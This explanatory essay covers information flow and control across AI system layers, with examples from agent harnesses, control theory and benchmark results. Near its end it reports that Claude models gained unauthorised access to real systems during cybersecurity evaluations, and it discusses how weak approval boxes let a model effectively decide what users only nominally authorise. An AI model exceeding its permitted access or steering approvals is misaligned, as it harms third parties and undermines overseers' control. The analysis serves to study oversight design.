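# Information flow between the layers of AI systems and what each layer can control

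## What are the layers of an AI system, and what passes between them?

An AI assistant that can search a mailbox or edit files usually has several parts, one of which is a language model. The model takes in text and produces text. Other software collects the model's input, carries out the actions specified in its output, and shows the outcome to a person. Each part works only with what the other parts pass to it, so what they include or leave out affects what it can do.

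A *layer* is a part of an AI system that receives information, processes it and passes information on. A *boundary* is the point where one layer passes information to another. (Many engineers call it an interface, which is easily confused with the user interface, itself a layer.) Most products have four layers. The model is a large neural network that turns a sequence of text into more text. Tools are programs that the system can run at the model's request, such as a mailbox search or a command line. The orchestration layer is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and starts other agents. Engineers also call it the harness or the scaffold, and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The user interface lets people give instructions, see results and approve or stop actions.

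Real products and research papers draw these lines differently. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents and divided the harness alone into seven subsystems, with tools as one of the seven and a separate layer through which people and programs drive the whole. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, divide systems into models, algorithms and tools, with no place for the user interface. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, use models, components and the design that connects them. The terms vary too. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the construction of the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for everything after it, whereas Barbaste and colleagues treat the two words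 as near-synonyms. The division into four layers is one choice among several, and its merit is that the layers differ in what information reaches them.

The orchestration layer can be very small. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, has about 100 lines of code and a single tool. Its benchmark results are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, although the results are self-reported and the systems used different models. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the larger systems mainly add safety, error recovery, cost management and room for extensions.

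The choice of orchestration layer, or harness, may affect how well a given model performs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test in which the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The test had only 50 tasks, so the scores represent one success and six, too few to give the ratio much weight. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They held the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 bug-fixing tasks each. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write). Drops in quality most often accompanied changes to two components, the one that communicates with the model and the one that manages its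 input. Ben Sghaier and colleagues think this is probably because these components control how information reaches and leaves the model. Their evidence is consistent with that explanation, but a correlation within one product does not establish it.

### The agent loop

The orchestration layer runs the system as a loop. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describe essentially the same cycle:

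1. The orchestration layer sends the model the history of the conversation, together with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to run a tool, in a format that software can parse.
3. If the output is a request, the orchestration layer runs the tool or refuses to.
4. The orchestration layer appends the result to the history and goes back to the first step. Once the model returns an answer without a tool request, the loop ends and the answer goes to the user interface.

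The model only requests tool calls. Costa and colleagues point out that the application is responsible for deciding whether to execute them. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes the same division, in which Claude picks the tools and the developer controls whether the calls run. When a rule blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result. It then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

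A model's *context* is all the text and other data it receives for one step. The user's words may be a small part of it. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a description of the sandbox (the restricted space in which commands run), any instructions it finds in configuration and project files, and the current folder. OpenAI's server then adds its own system message and sets the order of the opening items. Codex's orchestration layer therefore runs partly on the user's machine and partly on OpenAI's server.

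Each message in the context carries a *role*, a tag that indicates its source. Costa and colleagues list four: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the user's messages, assistant for the model's earlier output, and tool for tool results. In Codex, roles also determine how much weight the content should have, with system first, then developer, user and assistant. Anthropic's software returns tool results to the model as user messages and often delivers a project's instruction file the same way, so "user" does not always mean that a person typed the words. This ambiguity matters for prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in outside data as an instruction.

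A model can also pass part of a task to a *subagent*, another model instance with its own context, which does the work and reports back. To the first model, a subagent looks much like a tool, and Codex offers delegation as a set of tools. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares five coding agents that support subagents and finds that each uses a different mechanism.

Long tasks run into the limit on how much context a model can take. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw all check the length of the history as part of the loop. Above a threshold, they replace the history with a shorter version, a step known as *compaction*. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code glossary that instructions given only in the conversation may be lost during compaction.

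### One request, followed through the loop

Costa and colleagues give an example that involves all four layers. A user asks an assistant to summarise their recent emails on Project X and send the summary to their manager. Suppose the assistant has three tools: a mailbox search, a staff directory and a tool for sending mail.

The user interface passes the sentence to the orchestration layer, which adds the developer's instructions and the three tool descriptions and sends everything to the model. The model returns a request to search the mailbox for "Project X". Searching changes nothing, so the orchestration layer runs the search without requesting approval. The search tool returns the newest ten of the forty matching emails. The orchestration layer adds these ten to the history and queries the model again.

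On the second pass, the model requests a directory lookup, which returns the manager's address. On the third pass, it writes the summary inside a tool request, with one field for the recipient and another for the body of the email. The developer requires approval for outgoing mail, so the orchestration layer holds the request while the user interface shows a box with the manager's address and two buttons. The user presses "Allow", the tool sends the email, and a confirmation is added to the history. On the fourth pass, the model returns a sentence telling the user that the summary is on its way, and the loop ends.

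Every layer worked as designed, but the manager got a summary of only ten of the forty emails. The search tool did not report a total, so nothing in the model's context indicated that thirty more existed. The user might have noticed that emails were missing from the summary, but the approval box showed only an address.

### What reaches each layer

The table shows the usual arrangement for systems like the email assistant. Products vary, and a developer can often fill a gap by passing on more information.

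| Layer | What it receives | What it never sees | What it can do | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The context: instructions, tool descriptions, history, tool results | Anything that the tools or the orchestration layer left out | Write answers; request tool calls and choose their arguments | Steps that depend on its own request |
| Tools | The arguments of one call, and the credentials that come with it | The rest of the conversation; the results of other tools | Read and change files, mailboxes and other outside systems | Calls with invalid arguments or without authorisation |
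| Orchestration layer | User messages, model output, tool results, settings | The model's internal computation; effects that a tool does not report | Select, order and shorten the context; run tools; start subagents | Any tool call that has to pass through it |
| User interface | The user's input; whatever the orchestration layer sends for display | The full context as the model receives it | Pass on instructions; show results; collect approvals | Steps that wait for approval; the rest of a run, if the user stops it |

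Some of these entries follow from written design principles. Under the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, the full conversation stays in the host application. Each tool server gets only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. This principle governs what the host sends by default, but the model writes the arguments of each tool call, so it can still copy any part of its context into them.

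The orchestration layer has access to the most information of the four layers, but it cannot read or control everything. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a readable summary plus an encrypted block, which it can send back to OpenAI's server but cannot read. Codex's sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own restrictions, so Codex can decline to call such a tool but does not restrict what the tool does once called.

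### Amount, form and direction

The amount of information that crosses a boundary is separate from the form it takes. The same fact can travel as free text, a value in a fixed field, a label on other data, or a yes or no. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) shows two of these forms in its weather examples. One tool returns a few lines of text that mention the temperature. Another returns named fields with declared types, so the temperature has to be a number. A model can use either reply, but ordinary software does much better with the fields because it can compare the number with a limit or reject a reply that lacks it.

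In the email example, the recipient's address has its own field, so the orchestration layer can enforce a rule such as "send only to addresses within the company". Suppose the user had also asked for the summary to leave out the budget figures. That is a *constraint*, an instruction about how to do the task, and it travels as free text. The orchestration layer can deliver it to the model word for word, but conventional software cannot check the summary against it, so the layer would need a second model to read both. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) tells companies that organisations which write their standards into a project's instruction file "have documented an intention". It counts an instruction in that file as a preference and a permission rule as a control.

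Labels carry information about other information. Examples include message roles and the security labels that Costa and colleagues use to mark data as secret or untrusted. An approval carries very little information. "Allow" permits the orchestration layer to proceed but doesn't show whether the user checked the address, the text or neither.

Instructions go down from the user through the orchestration layer and the model to the tools, and their form changes on the way. One sentence from the user may become a search term, then the recipient and body of an email. Reports come back up from the tools and tend to get shorter. Forty emails may be cut to ten, the ten summarized in a paragraph, and the user told only that the email was sent. A lower layer may do the wrong thing if an instruction loses information on the way down, and the layers above may have no reason to correct it if the report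 loses information on the way up. The Model Context Protocol partly addresses the loss of information in reports. Applications should pass a tool's own error messages to the model, which can often repair its request, but they may withhold errors about the request's structure, which a model is less likely to be able to fix.

### Control

*Control* is a layer's ability to make the outcome depend on its own choice in the way it intends. For software without intentions, the purpose its developers gave it counts instead. Control requires both power, meaning that some choice open to the layer changes the outcome, and enough knowledge to tell which choice leads to the intended outcome. The email assistant can have either without the other.

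The sending tool can deliver a message to any address, but it has no information about who the manager is or what the user asked for, so it will also deliver to a wrong address. The user can block the email at the approval box but has little basis for deciding, because the box does not show the text. Showing the summary in the box would help the user decide, but adding more buttons would not.

A layer can also have relevant information but no way to act on it. Suppose the developer has approved all internal mail in advance, and the directory still lists the manager the user had until last week. The user knows about the change but has no chance to correct the recipient before the message is sent. Similarly, if a search tool reports forty matches but cannot return more than ten, the model has evidence that its summary is incomplete but cannot complete it. It can still mention the gap in its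 answer so that the user can act.

Costa and colleagues describe a system designed to let a model act on data without seeing it. Their variable-passing planner, a version of the software that directs the loop, stores each tool result in memory and gives the model only a name for it. The model can use that name as an argument in a later request, and the software fills in the contents. The model could therefore forward the newest email to the manager without receiving any of its text.

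The design limits which tasks the system can complete. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final response, solves it whatever the data contain. A variable-passing planner that cannot look inside its variables can solve only tasks of this kind. In their example, it cannot complete everything due today in a to-do app, because the next step depends on what the list contains. Nor can it summarise the emails on Project X, because the model has not received their text. To do so, the planner would need a tool that reveals the stored emails, or a second model that reads them for it.

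## Why does information limit control, and can the flow be measured?

A layer can match its action to the situation only if the information it receives distinguishes one situation from another. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of regulation and communication in machines and living things, quantified this requirement in the 1950s. Their best-known result is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby concluded that the amount of information a channel can carry limits how much regulation anyone can achieve through it.

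### Eight situations and one bit

Suppose a model uses a tool to turn a dial with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. A fault has left the dial at one of these positions, each equally likely, and the model has to return it to 0. The tool can turn the dial back by any number of steps from 0 to 7, wrapping round from position 0 to position 7, so each starting position needs a different turn. A sensor reads the position exactly, but the orchestration layer passes on only one bit of the reading, which shows whether the dial is in the lower half (0 to 3) or the upper half (4 to 7).

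The model can choose one turn for "lower" and another for "upper". Each turn is right for exactly one starting position, so the model succeeds in at most two of the eight cases. Choosing turns at random does not raise this limit. For each message, the probabilities of the eight turns add up to one, so the chances of success across all eight positions add up to at most two, one for each message. The same limit applies to any other one-bit message, such as "odd" or "even".

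Ashby's law covers the general case. It uses a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in each cell. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, a regulator with r rows and c columns cannot hold the outcomes to fewer than r/c. Ashby uses *variety* to mean the number of distinguishable states, or the logarithm of that number. *Ashby Ch 11*, a set of online notes on the relevant chapter, also gives the logarithmic form, in which the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the regulator. The dial's table has eight rows, and a model with one bit can use only two columns, so at least four outcomes remain. The model reaches this minimum if it turns the dial back by 0 steps for "lower" and by 4 for "upper", which leaves the dial at 0, 1, 2 or 3.

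The *Law of Requisite Variety* entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, gives two versions of the law. In one, the available information limits how much appropriate selection a regulator can perform. In the other, the regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates. The model in the example can use all eight turns and lacks only information. If it received the exact position but the tool offered only two turns, at least four final positions would again remain. A layer can therefore lose as much control from having too few actions as from having too little information.

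The condition on the columns is easy to overlook. If the tool also had a reset button that returned the dial to 0 from any position, that button's column would contain the same outcome in all eight rows, and the model could succeed every time without any reading. A second entry, Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, uses such cases to criticise the slogan that only variety can destroy variety. Its example is a bacterium that copes with a complex environment even though it can only speed up or slow down its random movements.

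Software has many resets, such as restoring a folder from a backup, which repairs the folder whatever the damage was. But restoring it also deletes any useful work done since the backup, and a layer needs information about that work to tell whether the reset is worth it.

### Uncertainty and feedback

Counting cases works when they are all equally likely. *Entropy* extends the count to other situations. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

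H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A dial with eight equally likely positions has 3 bits of uncertainty. *Mutual information*, written I(X;C), is the reduction in uncertainty about X from knowing C, H(X) − H(X|C). If X is the dial's position and C is the message "lower half" or "upper half", C leaves four equally likely positions, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit about the dial.

An error rate is a poor substitute for this measure. Ashby repeats an example from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in which a line carries equal numbers of zeros and ones and gets 1% of them wrong. The line delivers 0.919 bits per symbol rather than 0.99, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. If someone cuts the line and the receiver tosses a coin for each symbol, half the symbols still come out right, although no information has arrived. Similarly, a model that fills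 a gap in its context with a plausible guess may be right fairly often.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, used these quantities to compare two kinds of control. An open-loop controller acts without any information about the current state of the system, like a timer that switches the heating on at six. A closed-loop controller uses feedback, like a thermostat. Let X be the state before the action, X′ the state after it, and C the state of the controller. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

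H(X) − H(X′) ≤ (the largest reduction possible without feedback) + I(X;C).

Each bit of information a controller has about a system lets it remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could remove without observing the system.

In a longer follow-up paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd point out that a feedback controller that has taken its reading is like an open-loop controller that starts from a narrower set of possible states. On average, the reading reduces the uncertainty by I(X;C). The action can then remove no more uncertainty than the best open-loop action could, where "best" means best over every possible starting distribution, because the reading changes the distribution on which the action works. The same limit holds for an observer who has not seen the reading, because that observer is at least as uncertain about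 the final state as the controller is.

Turning the dial only permutes its positions. If the model turns it three steps without a reading, the eight positions remain equally likely, so the largest reduction in uncertainty without feedback is zero. With one bit of information, the uncertainty can fall from 3 bits to 2 at best. Turning the dial by 0 or 4 steps, depending on the reading, achieves this because it leaves four equally likely positions. In Touchette and Lloyd's smaller example, a controller can either leave a single bit alone or flip it. Without information, it cannot make the bit more predictable, but if it receives the bit's value, it can produce a 0 every time.

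| Bits the model receives about the dial | Cases it can get right, at most | Uncertainty left about the final position, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 8 | 3 bits |
| 1 | 2 of 8 | 2 bits |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 8 of 8 | 0 bits |

How much information a controller needs depends on its actions. Touchette and Lloyd distinguish actions that map states one to one, such as turning a dial, from actions that merge several states into one, such as a reset. A merging action reduces uncertainty even if the controller hasn't measured the state. An unreliable action increases uncertainty because one starting state can lead to several results. An agent whose tools sometimes fail silently therefore needs information about the results just to keep its uncertainty from growing.

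Touchette and Lloyd analyse a chaotic system in which every available action magnifies small differences, adding at least λ bits of uncertainty per step. To keep the state within a fixed range, the controller must receive at least λ bits per step. One accurate measurement at the start is not enough, because it becomes less useful as uncertainty grows. Something similar probably applies to an agent that works for hours on files that other people are also editing, although nobody can calculate λ in that case.

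These results do not depend on how the controller chooses its action. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) stresses that a related family of limits also holds for any stabilising controller that uses only past and present information, including those trained by reinforcement learning or deep learning. A better model can get closer to the bound but cannot exceed it.

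A better model may, however, start with less uncertainty. Suppose that the dial is at position 3 in 90% of cases and that the other seven positions share the rest equally. The initial uncertainty is then only about 0.75 bits, and a model that always turns the dial back three steps is right 90% of the time without a reading. Language models learn a lot of this kind of background knowledge in training, which helps explain why assistants often handle vague requests well. This knowledge does not help in the other 10% of cases, because without a reading the model cannot distinguish them from the usual case and has no reason to act differently.

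### What a later layer cannot recover

In the dial example, the sensor had all 3 bits and the orchestration layer dropped two of them. The *data processing inequality* describes what follows for the layers after it. Take a chain X → Z → Y, in which Y depends on X only through Z. Then

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z).

The last layer cannot have more information about the source than the middle layer passed on. To see why, consider what Y and Z together reveal about X. One can count Z's contribution first and then whatever Y adds, or Y's contribution first and then whatever Z adds:

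I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

Y was made from Z alone, so it adds nothing once Z is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

The email assistant from the earlier example is a chain of this kind. Its search tool returned ten of forty matching emails. The model may infer something about the missing thirty from those ten, for instance from a quoted reply, but it cannot work out a budget figure that appears only in the missing emails. It can still write a figure, and the user has no more information than the model to check it against.

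Text can sometimes be dropped without losing information. Ashby describes a source that produces the letters a, b, c and d according to fixed probabilities, with an entropy of 0.92 bits per letter. Replacing every a and every d with the letter X leaves the entropy at 0.92 bits per letter, so no information is lost. The original letters can be recovered because a is always followed by b or c, while d is always followed by a or d. An X before another X must therefore have been a d, and any other X must have been an a. An orchestration layer can likewise delete the tenth copy of a file header without losing information, since the remaining copies imply it, but a sentence that the user typed only once can't be recovered this way.

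The inequality also holds only if the chain is the only route from the source. A coding agent that has received a shortened version of a file can bypass the chain by opening the file again. This helps only if the original is still available and the agent, unlike the email assistant, has some sign that the short version left something out.

### Measuring the flow between two models

Many AI products contain a chain of this form, in which one model summarises long material and another works from the summary. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured how much information passes through such a chain. They call the two models the compressor and the predictor, which we call the summariser and the reader. X is the original document, Z is the summary, and Y is the reader's answer to a question Q. In most of the experiments, the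 summariser also receives Q. The paper treats the summariser as a noisy channel because the same document can produce different summaries on different runs.

Exact mutual information between two long texts is out of reach, because it would require the probability of a summary over all possible documents. He and colleagues estimate it from a sample. They take N documents, have the summariser write M summaries of each, and compute

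I(X;Z|Q) ≈ the average, over all summaries z, of log p(z | its own document, Q) − log [the average of p(z | x, Q) over all N documents x].

A summary contributes zero if the summariser would have been equally likely to write it for any of the documents, because the two terms are then equal. It contributes log N if the summariser would have written it only for its actual source. This is the most a summary can contribute, and therefore the ceiling on the estimate, because the average in the second term includes the source and so is never less than 1/N of the probability in the first. For the three question-answering datasets, He and colleagues used 20 documents with 20 summaries of each, so the ceiling is about 4.3 bits, although a single patient record in one of the datasets runs to more than 5,000 words.

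Given this ceiling, the estimate shows how reliably one could match a summary to its source among 20 candidates. A few distinctive dates may be enough to make the match, even if the summary doesn't answer the question. Summarisers with 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) sometimes assigned high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues mostly used a different model with 7 or 8 billion parameters to calculate the probabilities. Changing this substitute model shifted the estimates by a constant amount but didn't change the trends, so comparisons between summarisers are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

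The experiments used five datasets: LongHealth (synthetic patient records), FinanceBench (company filings), QASPER (scientific papers), WildChat (conversations with chatbots) and FineWeb (web pages). The summarisers came mainly from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, though a few trials used Qwen 3. The readers were GPT-4o, Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and a Qwen 2.5 model with 72 billion.

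#### Enlarging the summariser or the reader

On LongHealth, replacing a Qwen 2.5 summariser of about 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%. Replacing a reader of 70 billion parameters with one of 405 billion raised accuracy by no more than 12% on LongHealth and no more than 1% on FinanceBench. The larger summariser also wrote summaries that were 4.6 times shorter and carried 5.5 times as many bits of mutual information per token. Because the summaries were shorter, each took only 1.3% more computation to produce.

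The comparison is uneven because a summariser with 1.5 billion parameters has more room to improve than a reader with 70 billion, which is already strong. Accuracy rose when He and colleagues moved from the smallest reader to those with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and levelled off only after that. A regression over the full range of readers, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, gives better support. It ranked the summariser's model family as the most important factor, followed by the summariser's size and then the reader's size. The data processing inequality suggests a pattern like this, since a larger reader cannot restore a fact that is missing from the summary.

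Shortening sometimes improved results. On LongHealth, systems with summarisers of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored four percentage points higher than GPT-4o working from the full records. In a test on 20 research tasks, GPT-4o scored 2.3% higher with summaries from a Qwen model than with the uncompressed search results, at 28.1% of the cost. Both results are consistent with the inequality, which limits the information available to the reader. Real readers use long inputs imperfectly, and a good summary can help them find the relevant passage. A layer may therefore get more usable information from a boundary that selects well than from one that passes on everything.

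Accuracy and estimated information hardly changed when He and colleagues asked for summaries of three, six or nine sentences. They also let a reader ask the summariser follow-up questions. A second round increased the mutual information, but a third brought no further improvement.

#### Correlation with performance

For documents from FineWeb, He and colleagues report a correlation of −0.84 between mutual information and perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds the correct answer. Lower perplexity is better, so the negative correlation means that more mutual information went with better performance. Mutual information accounted for 71% of the variation in perplexity. They conclude that estimating mutual information can predict a system's performance without testing the whole system on each task.

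The correlation is strong, but it comes from one family of summarisers on fact-extraction tasks. Larger summarisers produced both higher mutual information and better answers, so model size could explain part of the correlation. A more convincing test would check whether, among summaries by the same model, those with more bits led to better answers.

#### Three kinds of error

He and colleagues also sorted the summarisers' errors into three groups. The summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3% of cases, contained nothing relevant in 33.3%, and left out some of the necessary details in 30.4%.

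The examples from the patient records show how differently these errors look to the reader. One question was when a patient was first diagnosed with heart disease. The record mentioned a heart attack in 1989, but the summary gave October 1995, the date of a kidney biopsy, and the reader repeated it. Another question was about a heart procedure in May 1995, which the record listed under "Other Diagnoses". The summary described a hospital stay in 2020 instead, and the reader gave no answer. A third was where a patient's cancer had spread. The record showed seven sites, but the summary had reduced several of them to "multiple metastases", so the reader's list was incomplete.

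A reader that finds nothing relevant in a summary can at least report the gap or ask again, but a reader given a fluent summary with the wrong date has no reason to do either. A summary that gives the exact dates of a hospital stay but doesn't help answer the question also shows the estimator's weakness, because it should still be easy to match to its source.

All of these experiments measured answers to questions or the predictability of text, not whether an agent took the right action or whether a person could still direct it. He and colleagues focused on models that do not reason at length before answering and on a single exchange between summariser and reader. Newer models have replaced the ones they used, so the specific ratios may no longer apply, although the inequality behind the experiments holds for any model.

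### Formal and real authority

The controllers discussed so far had to act on whatever information they received, but a person in charge can also accept the proposal of someone better informed. Aghion and Tirole (1997) developed an economic theory of this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but often little real authority.

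In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose one project from several that look identical until someone investigates. Some of the projects are so bad that neither person would choose blindly. The superior learns the value of every project with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how well the proposal serves her aims. She accepts it, because αB is better than nothing and an alternative picked at random could be much worse. Before the cost of investigating, her expected payoff is

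EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose the superior is informed 10% of the time and the subordinate 90%, and α is 0.8. The superior has the right to decide in every case, but she makes the choice herself in only 10% of them. In 81% she approves what the subordinate proposes, and in the remaining 9% neither knows enough to act. Her payoff is about three quarters of B, which may well be satisfactory.

The user of the email assistant was in a similar position when the approval box showed only an address. The user had formal authority over the email, but the model in effect determined its text. Overload makes this worse. According to Aghion and Tirole, a superior who supervises too many activities has little time to learn about each, so she endorses many proposals that are not the best for her. A user who must approve every command of a busy coding agent faces the same shortage of time.

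The theory suggests that an uninformed superior can keep some real authority if one of the serious projects would harm her and the subordinate can supply evidence that she can verify. She can then refuse every proposal until he has ruled out the harmful project. An approval box that displays the exact text in the sending tool's arguments provides this kind of evidence, but the model's own description of the email does not.

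In Aghion and Tirole's model, whether the subordinate gains from sharing what he knows depends on two quantities. The first, β, is the fraction of his maximum benefit that he can expect when the superior gets her favourite project. The second, e, is his own chance of being informed. He gains from making it easier for her to investigate only if β is greater than e. A well-informed subordinate whose aims differ from hers therefore does better by keeping her uninformed.

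Aghion and Tirole's argument may not fully apply to software, because it assumes people with private interests. They argue that a superior who interferes less gets more initiative from her subordinates, which depends on human motivation. The rest of the argument can apply even if a language model has no interests of its own. Its proposals can differ from what the user wants because it misunderstood the request, and this lowers α just as a conflict of interest would. Users tend to approve proposals because they lack information the model has and trust it enough that approval seems better than refusal.

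### What counting bits leaves out

The bounds give the minimum information that a task requires, but a layer with that much information can still fail. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient. If the model receives all 3 bits about the dial but returns it to position 5 every time, the final position is perfectly predictable but always wrong. Similarly, if an assistant sends every summary to last week's manager, the recipient is certain but the summaries go to the wrong person.

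The number of bits also does not show whether they are relevant to the task. Suppose the model must switch on a lamp whenever the dial is at an odd position. A message that reports "odd" or "even" and one that reports "lower" or "upper" both carry exactly 1 bit about the dial's position, but the first is sufficient for the task and the second does not help at all.

The most important information may be a tiny part of the total. In the email example, whether the constraint on budget figures applies is a yes-or-no fact, which takes at most one bit, whereas the ten emails may contain thousands of bits. If the orchestration layer shortened the history by dropping the constraint but keeping all the emails, a measure of the total information preserved would barely change. A better measure would be I(T;Z), the information that the shortened text Z carries about T, the fact on which the decision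 depends. Someone has to specify T in advance. Experiments on compaction do this by planting a constraint in the history, then checking whether the agent still obeys it afterwards.

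## What does the model know about the system it runs in?

A language model learns about the system around it only from its training and its context. Training can teach it how file systems and mail servers usually behave, for example, but not how a particular installation is set up or what has changed since its training data was collected. If the model tests something, for instance by calling a tool, the result also reaches it through the context.

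General knowledge can mislead a model about its own situation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that saw system clocks showing a date in 2026 and concluded that someone had staged the environment. The date was correct, but the model's training data had probably ended earlier, which would explain the mistake.

### What a model usually cannot check

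A model receives a tool's name, its description (which can also carry instructions) and the results of its calls, but not the tool's code. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compared the actual behaviour of 34 tools from four agent benchmarks with their advertised behaviour and confirmed seven defects. In the clearest mismatch, a tool in a clinical benchmark reports that it has made each change to a record, although its designers built it to change nothing. An agent could discover this only by rereading the record, if it has a tool for that.

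Permissions are also hard for the model to see. The context may use the same words to describe a rule against leaving a folder and a sandbox that prevents it. The model finds out that a block exists when a call fails. If a call succeeds, nothing blocked it, but it may still have been unauthorised.

A model can find clues about whether a network is real or simulated, but it can seldom prove it, because a good simulation gives much the same replies as a real network and builders of security exercises add realistic details on purpose. The same is true of the purpose of a request, which a model mostly has to take on trust.

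Many orchestration layers cut long tool results at a fixed length, and a model that receives a shortened result without a marker cannot tell whether anything was removed. Researchers can have the same problem. *Harness or Model?* (2026) set out to compare a limit of 100,000 bytes with one of 30,000, but could not establish whether the lower limit had ever taken effect because the logs kept only 2,000-character previews of the results. Adding a marker may not help much, since agents rarely request the rest of an over-long response, according to a finding by Petrova and colleagues cited in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026).

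Three different faults could lead the email assistant to present its summary as complete when it never received thirty of the emails. In this case the search tool gave no total, so the fault was *missing information*. If the tool had reported "10 of 10 matches", the fault would have been *false information*. If it had reported "10 of 40" and the model had still presented its summary as complete, the fault would have been *information present but not used*. The user gets the same summary in all three cases, but each fault needs a fix in a different place. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 tasks, measures part of this distinction by counting skipped tool calls, ignored results and fabricated content separately.

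### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that makes it, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two orchestration layers (harnesses). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

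The two harnesses differ in what they give the model from its earlier steps. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also returns the model's private reasoning with each new request, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts the conversation when it grows long.

OpenAI had described the consequences two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model kept a record of its moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the score of an older model, GPT-5.6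 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and the model wrote about a sixth as much output. ARC Prize did not specify in its September description whether the cut-off still applied to Astra.

The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize published the full set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
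| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, Astra scored 36 to 81 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored higher with the Provider Adapter than it ever did with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also made the run cheaper at maximum effort, at about $17,300 instead of $26,100, probably because the model did not have to work out each game afresh before every move.

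The model and the games were the same, so the orchestration layer accounts for the difference. ARC Prize notes that the Standard harness supplies everything a player needs to solve each game, but the model lacked its own earlier conclusions. It could in principle derive them again from the record of moves while that record was still available, but it had to redo the work each time and often failed.

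ARC Prize changed both features together, so the comparison does not show which mattered more, and OpenAI did not report separate scores for its earlier experiment either. Each ARC Prize score also comes from a single run, so the differences within the right-hand column could be noise, but a gap of at least 36 points at all six settings is very unlikely to be. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness removes something Astra had learned to rely on. A model trained to keep its own notes might lose much less. The games are also deterministic and closed, so the results cannot be used to estimate how much an office assistant would gain.

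The figures also can't be used to compare models unless the harness is the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

### A false description of the network

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of text on another machine in a fictional network. Another company, Irregular, had built the evaluation environments.

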